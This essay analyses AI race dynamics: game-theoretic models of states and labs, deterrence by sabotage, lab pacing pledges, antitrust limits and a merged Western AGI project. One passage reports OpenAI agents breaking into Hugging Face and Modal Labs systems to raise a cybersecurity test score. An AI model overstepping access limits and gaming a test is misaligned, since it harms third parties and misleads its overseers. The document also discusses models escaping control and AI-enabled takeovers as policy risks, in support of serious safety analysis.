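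*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that a forecast like this encourages the dangerous rivalry it predicts. That could happen even if Aschenbrenner is right about how Washington would react to superintelligence.

His advice on security still holds if labs remain in charge, because a stolen model is just as useful to China whether a company or a government trained it. But the lab would decide how much to spend on protecting the model, and most of the loss from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. The government therefore has a reason to set the security standard.

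Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China depends more heavily on the state being in command. Washington would have to control superintelligence to promise not to use it against China. Aschenbrenner fears that the chief executive of a private lab might be able to overthrow the American government, in which case the United States would be defeated even if an American lab won the race.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

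Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of the case for racing but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A country that raced would then have to avoid war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

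War is a danger because a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project first. The leading country could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety. Better protection against spies would not solve the problem, because rivals that could no longer keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

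Loss of control becomes more likely because an AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for other countries to catch up. That speed would leave researchers very little time to learn how to control it. If they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country and end the democracy that the race was meant to defend. If the country had an 80% chance of avoiding each danger, given that it had avoided the ones before it, its chance of avoiding all three would be 51%.

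Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for the game they describe.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the other state is more than 11% likely to show it too, so verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

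A state with a gloomier view of its rival could still race. In another of their examples, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. To change their minds, an agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

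The argument assumes that only rich states in control of labs, data centres and chip factories could build a superintelligence, so its players are states. If an American company built one without its government's direction, China would still be afraid and the system could still escape control. But the company would suffer only part of the harm from a war, and its leaders might want concentrated power, since they would hold it. A race can therefore defeat a state's aims without defeating a lab's.

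A similar problem arises inside a government. Katzke and Futerman treat the state as one actor that wants to survive, yet they also warn that one part of it could overpower the rest. A president who expected to command the superintelligence might not count that as a loss, and so might not be in a trust dilemma even though the country would be.

Private labs also make verification harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian technology and the technology is not integrated into the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That is plausible for a separate state programme, but a company can develop its most advanced system in the data centres that serve its customers, and sell early versions of it. Inspectors would then have to examine the company's ordinary business.

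### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect states to attack a rival's project, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country bids for dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no country makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this standoff.

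Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or making its chips fail more often. They could move on to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, because sabotage is fairly easy. A newly discovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would let a rival spy on most AI companies. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

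Successful sabotage stops a training run no matter who ordered it, but a threat prevents the run only if it influences whoever decides to start it. A private lab would fear some threats more than others. Suppose a successful training run is worth $40 billion to a lab, and sabotage would instead cost the lab $30 billion in damaged equipment. The lab should not start if it thinks sabotage is more than 57% likely. A threat against an American port or power grid would affect the lab's decision much less, because most of the damage would fall on other people. To prevent the run with that kind of threat, China would have to persuade Washington, which would then have to stop the lab.

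The US government might not know that there was anything to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and could fit a decade of progress into a year. A lab that uses AI to build better AI, as Anthropic does, could approach a recursion through its normal work, before any official had decided to bid for dominance. If China attacked then, it would be punishing the United States for a choice that the US government had not made.

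Misjudgement is another danger. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals could easily disagree about who is ahead. A private lab adds to the uncertainty, because China would have to judge both what the lab had built and whether Washington was backing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that powerful corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". Yet they recommend only light regulation at home, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, and they reject nationalisation. Under those rules, the US government would have to answer to China for projects that it did not direct. Inspections could reduce the problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would reveal only whether a project was breaking the rules. A government would still need the legal power to send them into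 a private lab.

In one respect, private labs suit deterrence better than a government project would. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner wants American projects to be that resistant. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to stop well-financed terrorists, but not the most determined efforts of the most capable states. A country can't fully follow both plans, because the security that protects its lead would also rule out milder sabotage.

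Hendrycks and colleagues argue that pauses would fail. Governments see AI as a route to military dominance, and a voluntary pause by industry, they say, cannot change this. Armed forces want AI that can hack and operate autonomously, which are the same abilities that are supposed to trigger a pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

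These reasons cast more doubt on whether governments would stop than on whether labs could. If the leading American labs all paused, a government that wanted to continue would have to compel or replace them. Either would take time, so an industry pause might last for a while even if the government opposed it.

Deterrence would also be temporary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will lead to slow, internationally supervised development with very little tolerance for risk. They take their standard for acceptable risk from the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, Compton answered three in a million. So even in a government programme, a scientist set the limit, and the state did not act as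 a single decision-maker.

### A moratorium in each state's interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when two self-interested states would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence to a race. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if either loses control of a superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its AI causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

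Racing makes a state more likely to win. How much more depends on σ, which stands for technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a little extra speed makes a big difference. The advantage from racing is

B = (1 − s)/σ

Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning is

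0.5/(0.5 + 0.5e<sup>−1.5</sup>) = 82%

Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that expects its rival to race will pause only if C is at least 8.9. The payoffs to one state are:

| What happens | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
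| I race, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| I pause, the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". A C of 1 gives Preemption, in which racing is each state's best reply to anything the other does. A C of 3 gives Trust, in which each state wants to do whatever the other does. A C of 10 gives Safe Harmony, in which both states pause whatever they expect from each other.

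Their remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. So a country with a large lead can have good reason to slow down and still be unable to get its rival to do the same.

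The threshold for a stable mutual pause between equals is fairly sensitive to the inputs. It drops from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or if σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

The moratorium in this model works like a slow race in which both sides take every precaution, because one state still wins after a mutual pause. The model also ends as soon as one state develops superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might then build its own, so a stable moratorium in their sense would not be enough for existential security.

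The model makes the state a single player by treating the safety level as government policy. Roussel and colleagues allow only two levels because they think governments decide this way. In practice, labs usually choose the level, so the paper's caveat about nested games applies to them as well as to politicians. If C is 3 for a government and a lab counts only a tenth of that cost as its own, the lab acts as if C were 0.3. The government is then in the world of Trust while its lab is in the world of Preemption. The lab would want to join a mutual pause only if the government's C reached about 16.

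However, a moratorium could survive some disobedience. When C is 3, a state does better to pause if it thinks the other country is at least 48% likely to pause. If it fully trusts the other government but thinks there is a 40% chance that its labs will cheat, it should still pause. The same doubt was enough to break the agreement in the RAND example. The amount of control a treaty requires therefore depends on the payoffs, and governments may not need full command of their labs.

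Roussel and colleagues believe that states are moving towards a stable moratorium because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a grave danger. They cite public polls, a 2023 statement on extinction risk, President Biden's executive order of the same year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up. But Trump has since revoked Biden's order, and the polls measure what citizens think, not what governments think. The signatories of the 2023 statement included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So some of the best evidence of growing concern is about labs, while the model depends on what governments believe.

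### Why Tan's states race anyway

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *The Suicide Region*, where no catastrophe is large enough to stop two states from racing. Two "sovereign agents" compete to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is not, each side loses D. The state that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

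leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe (π = 0.8) and the follower gets nothing. If D is 1,000, leading is worth −130 and following is worth −200. If D is 10,000, they are worth −1,930 and −2,000. Leading is better by 70 in both cases.

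When D is 1,000, a state will deploy to avoid coming second if the prize is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 262.5. The "suicide region" is the range between those two figures, and it widens as D grows.

The result depends on what happens if a state waits. In Tan's model, its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of catastrophe. If nobody would deploy, waiting would be worth 0, much better than −130. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a May 2026 revision, Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The game of building and pausing gives a similar result when the rival is certain to build.

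Roussel and colleagues find that a very large cost can make a state pause even if its rival races. In their model, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is safe. Pausing reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and that reduction is worth more as the cost, C, rises. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the risk. The two papers have the same players but disagree about whether one state's restraint can make the world safer.

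That disagreement leads to different predictions about the effect of a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident that raised both states' estimates of C from 1 to 3 would make a mutual pause stable. Tan expects an accident to make little difference unless it prompts governments to change the payoffs.

A larger loss from unsafe AGI (D) could even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with 70%. When D is 1,000, this difference adds 100 to the value of leading, and a larger D adds more. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and gives the lab leaders Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples. Tan's evidence that competitors are cutting back on safety also comes from labs, including OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband a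 safety team. The mathematics applies to both states and labs, but these examples are weak evidence of how states behave.

In a policy version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, Tan says that trust cannot stop the race and calls for a fundamental change to the game. One option is to make the leader share the prize equally, so that it gains nothing by being first. The other is to make the leader liable for a catastrophe. The revised paper sets the necessary liability at 2D, the combined loss of both players.

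Both of Tan's remedies suit labs better than states because they need an authority above the players, and one exists only if the players are labs in the same country. A government could make a company put up collateral before deploying an AGI (although no company could put up enough to cover human extinction), but nobody could make the United States or China do the same.

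## Security arguments that need labs in command: joint slowdowns, safety pledges and a single project

AI labs could try to reduce existential risk without waiting for a treaty. They could slow down together, hold back models that fail safety tests, or merge into one project. Each plan assumes that the people who run the labs can carry it out. A government could stop them by banning the cooperation, ordering a lab to keep going, or taking over the lab. A competitor that never joined could also undo what the others had achieved.

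### The campaign to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, rather than asking their employers to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

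A lab can still stop on its own for a while. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei turned the employees' request into a plan. Labs would let outside evaluators work inside them. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments would help where the law was an obstacle to such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Labs would keep training models. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers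 used the time well.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He also said the shift towards safety would be worth the sacrifice (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Elon Musk also responded favourably. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

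Agreeing on an actual speed is harder. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that the company will find it difficult to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method.

Anthropic has since decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports a delay in training.

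A fixed wait has little effect until AI research becomes very fast. If a lab takes 120 days to develop each generation of models, adding a 14-day wait makes it about 10% slower. If automation cut the work to 14 days, the same wait would halve the lab's speed, and if the work took one day, the wait would cut progress from 365 generations a year to about 24. So the rule slows Anthropic little today and would slow it most during the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears. The lab can presumably keep using its older models during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

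### How much time a slowdown can buy

However much labs agree to slow down, they gain only as much time for safety work as their lead over the fastest lab outside the agreement. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead of a Chinese lab that refuses to join, and they slow to half speed. The Chinese lab draws level after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of full speed instead, the Chinese lab draws level after about 11 months, but the Americans still gain eight.

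Eight months is roughly the lead over DeepSeek that the Commerce Department estimated in May, and it is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If export controls also held the Chinese lab to three quarters of the Americans' full speed, the Americans would gain 16 months by slowing to half speed. That may be why Amodei supports both talks with China and keeping the controls. The Chinese lab might also slow down without being forced to, if much of its progress comes from copying the leaders.

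Once the lead is gone, the labs have to speed up again or let the outsider overtake them. Amodei says authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. So if China doesn't join, his slowdown ends when the lead does. The slowdown would only postpone the danger unless researchers used the time to find a way to make advanced AI safe and later labs adopted it.

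### Whether labs may legally agree

American competition law may allow each lab to slow down on its own but forbid the labs to agree to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

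Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that judges might treat catastrophic AI risks differently. But a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and possible suits by state attorneys general even if the federal government chose not to sue.

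The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others. They then stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. A formal pact among the labs carries the greatest legal risk. If each lab instead has a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still looks like a direct pact. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk.

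Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that the labs had an agreement. If the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to, competition law hinders a slowdown most by discouraging them from reassuring each other.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not dispute that the companies' safety concerns are real. Amodei had written that some safety conversations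 would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence that they meant to.

The plaintiffs want an injunction as well as damages. Rich companies might be willing to pay damages in order to slow down, but an injunction could end their cooperation. A slowdown among labs could therefore fail even if no official opposed it.

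Antitrust law may leave labs some room to coordinate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes offer some protection for joint safety work. Sharing research on how to test models seems to carry much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release them, but the agreement on timing is the part of the plan that would slow the race.

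### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the labs want protection from competition. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, since the two would shield them from challengers. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the opposite political direction, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

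Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, in a post that The Code archived. He said Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the largest developers and help smaller ones. For example, SB 53, a California law that Anthropic backed, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He would also prefer a version of pacing that limits only the very best models and doesn't restrict labs that are catching up.

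This answers the charge of self-interest well, because a leader that slows down while others catch up gives up its lead, but it is a weaker answer on safety. Anthropic has warned, in an essay that Felstead quotes, that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors in a more crowded race also put more of their resources into speed. A rule that covers every lab may protect the companies that are ahead, while one that covers only the leaders brings more labs to the frontier. The labs could lift the limit once others had caught up, or extend it to each lab that reached the frontier, but extending it would require someone with authority over companies that never agreed to it.

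Congress could supply that authority. Felstead notes that if a law required every developer to stop at a specified level of capability, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but the consumers say in their complaint that Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time they sued.

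Prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want a bill on AI but that the White House may not welcome it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house. A joint slowdown that starts as an agreement between labs could end up depending on the same few politicians as a treaty.

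### Safety pledges and the rival who ignores them

A lab can also make a promise about its own models that needs nobody's agreement. The leading labs have published frameworks in which they test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. But the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each leave room to respond to a rival that takes less care:

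- **OpenAI.** The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- **Google DeepMind.** The Frontier Safety Framework (2025) presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt something similar.
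- **Anthropic.** Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy promised to hold models back until the right safeguards were ready, with an exception if a less careful rival was about to reach the same level. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone. Time magazine reported that the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

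The argument for such clauses is that a careful lab achieves little by holding back once a careless one has released something equally dangerous. This makes sense when the danger is misuse. If a rival's model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe by helping terrorists, a second model with the same weakness adds little, because the terrorists could already use the first. But such a clause can be reckless when the danger is that a model escapes human control, because the second model can escape too. If each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this way, the second nearly doubles the total risk, to just under 4%.

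The clauses also weaken the pledges as a group, because when every promise depends on the others, one careless lab can release them all. If six labs made unconditional promises and one broke its promise, five careful labs would remain. Anthropic's condition about leading the race has a similar weakness. If every lab adopted it, two labs that each thought the other was ahead could both carry on. Labs that keep their best models secret could easily make that mistake.

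Secrecy is a growing problem. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

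A pledge about releases would do little in that situation, because a lab could keep it while using an unsafe model to build the next one. Its rivals might never learn that they had a reason to invoke their clauses. Embedded evaluators and a delay before internal use address this danger more directly, though so far they depend on each lab's goodwill.

Pledges can spread between labs without an agreement. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some researchers join the company because of it. He asks them to explain their choice to the employers they turned down, and says those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but not the strategy, because Anthropic's place near the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.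 He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

A government could take over a lab and use a model that the lab had promised to withhold, as some American officials might want to do if they thought China was close behind. It could also make such promises compulsory. Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of self-improvement and of frontier development more broadly. He wants US states to be free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied.

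On their own, pledges reduce risk only while the leading labs think they can keep them without giving up too much. A new lab starts with no pledges, and a lab in trouble can rewrite its own, as Anthropic has already done. A law would also apply to new American labs and would be harder to change, but people could still point to a foreign lab and argue that restraint has become pointless.

### One project instead of several

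In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Merging all the leading Western labs into one government-backed project would apply that idea to the whole industry. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to organise something like this.

A merger replaces the players, whereas the other proposals change how they behave. Several labs that compete for customers become one organisation, and the government that backs it gains the command over research that states are assumed to have in models where they are the only players. The merged labs would not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate, and a president who signed a treaty with Beijing would have only one organisation to restrain.

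In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2024), of the research organisation Forethought, compare a single project with several competing ones on racing, security against theft, and the concentration of power. They find the effects on racing and security unclear. A single project would have fewer places to protect and get more help from the government, but it would also attract more determined spies, and a government could instead help several labs with security. They tentatively conclude that a merger would be a mistake, mainly because of the power it would give to whoever ran the project.

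The effect on racing is unclear because a merger removes rivals at home but may provoke one abroad. The model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity when capabilities are public, shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the best American lab is 0.2 ahead of another American lab, with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.8 ahead of a Chinese lab, with an enmity of 1:

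| Situation | Runner-up | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several American labs | American lab | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| One project, China does not react | Chinese lab | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| One project, China speeds up | Chinese lab | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The merger makes the race safer if the lead over China stays above 0.4, and more dangerous if it falls below that. China would probably react to some extent, since a government project to build AGI would be a clear sign that the United States was racing. The merged project might move faster, by pooling chips and researchers, or more slowly, if officials managed it badly. A merger therefore looks best when the United States has a large lead and can convince China that it will use the lead for safety.

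The danger from concentrated power does not depend on China. As long as several labs have comparable AI, anyone who tries to seize power with one lab's systems faces rival labs with systems nearly as good, and a government outside the labs that can intervene. A merger removes the rival labs and may make the government the project's owner instead of a check on it. Advanced AI could also do work that now requires thousands of officials, soldiers and engineers, any of whom might refuse an illegal order. A few people could then control the world's most powerful technology with little help from anyone else.

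Such a takeover could itself be an existential catastrophe. If a small group used superintelligence to make its rule permanent, humanity would survive but might never recover its prospects. Supporters of a merger can reply that private labs pose the same danger, and Aschenbrenner fears that a lab's head could overthrow the government. A public project would at least answer to courts, Congress and voters. But those checks work slowly, and secrecy would weaken all of them. The checks would be more convincing if no single official could direct the project's AI alone, and if people outside the president's control could inspect how officials used it.

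A merger would end the domestic race only as long as the government could keep new labs from starting. Suppose it costs $100 billion to match the project today and the cost halves every year. After five years, a newcomer would need about $3 billion, which many companies could raise. The government would have to control access to chips indefinitely, and other countries would have to do the same or join the project.

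Davidson and Hadshar also point out that a merger would be hard to reverse. Competing labs can merge later if their race becomes too dangerous, but a project that has gathered the researchers, chips and secrets in one place would have little reason to split up. The next president would also inherit the project, whatever their views on safety.
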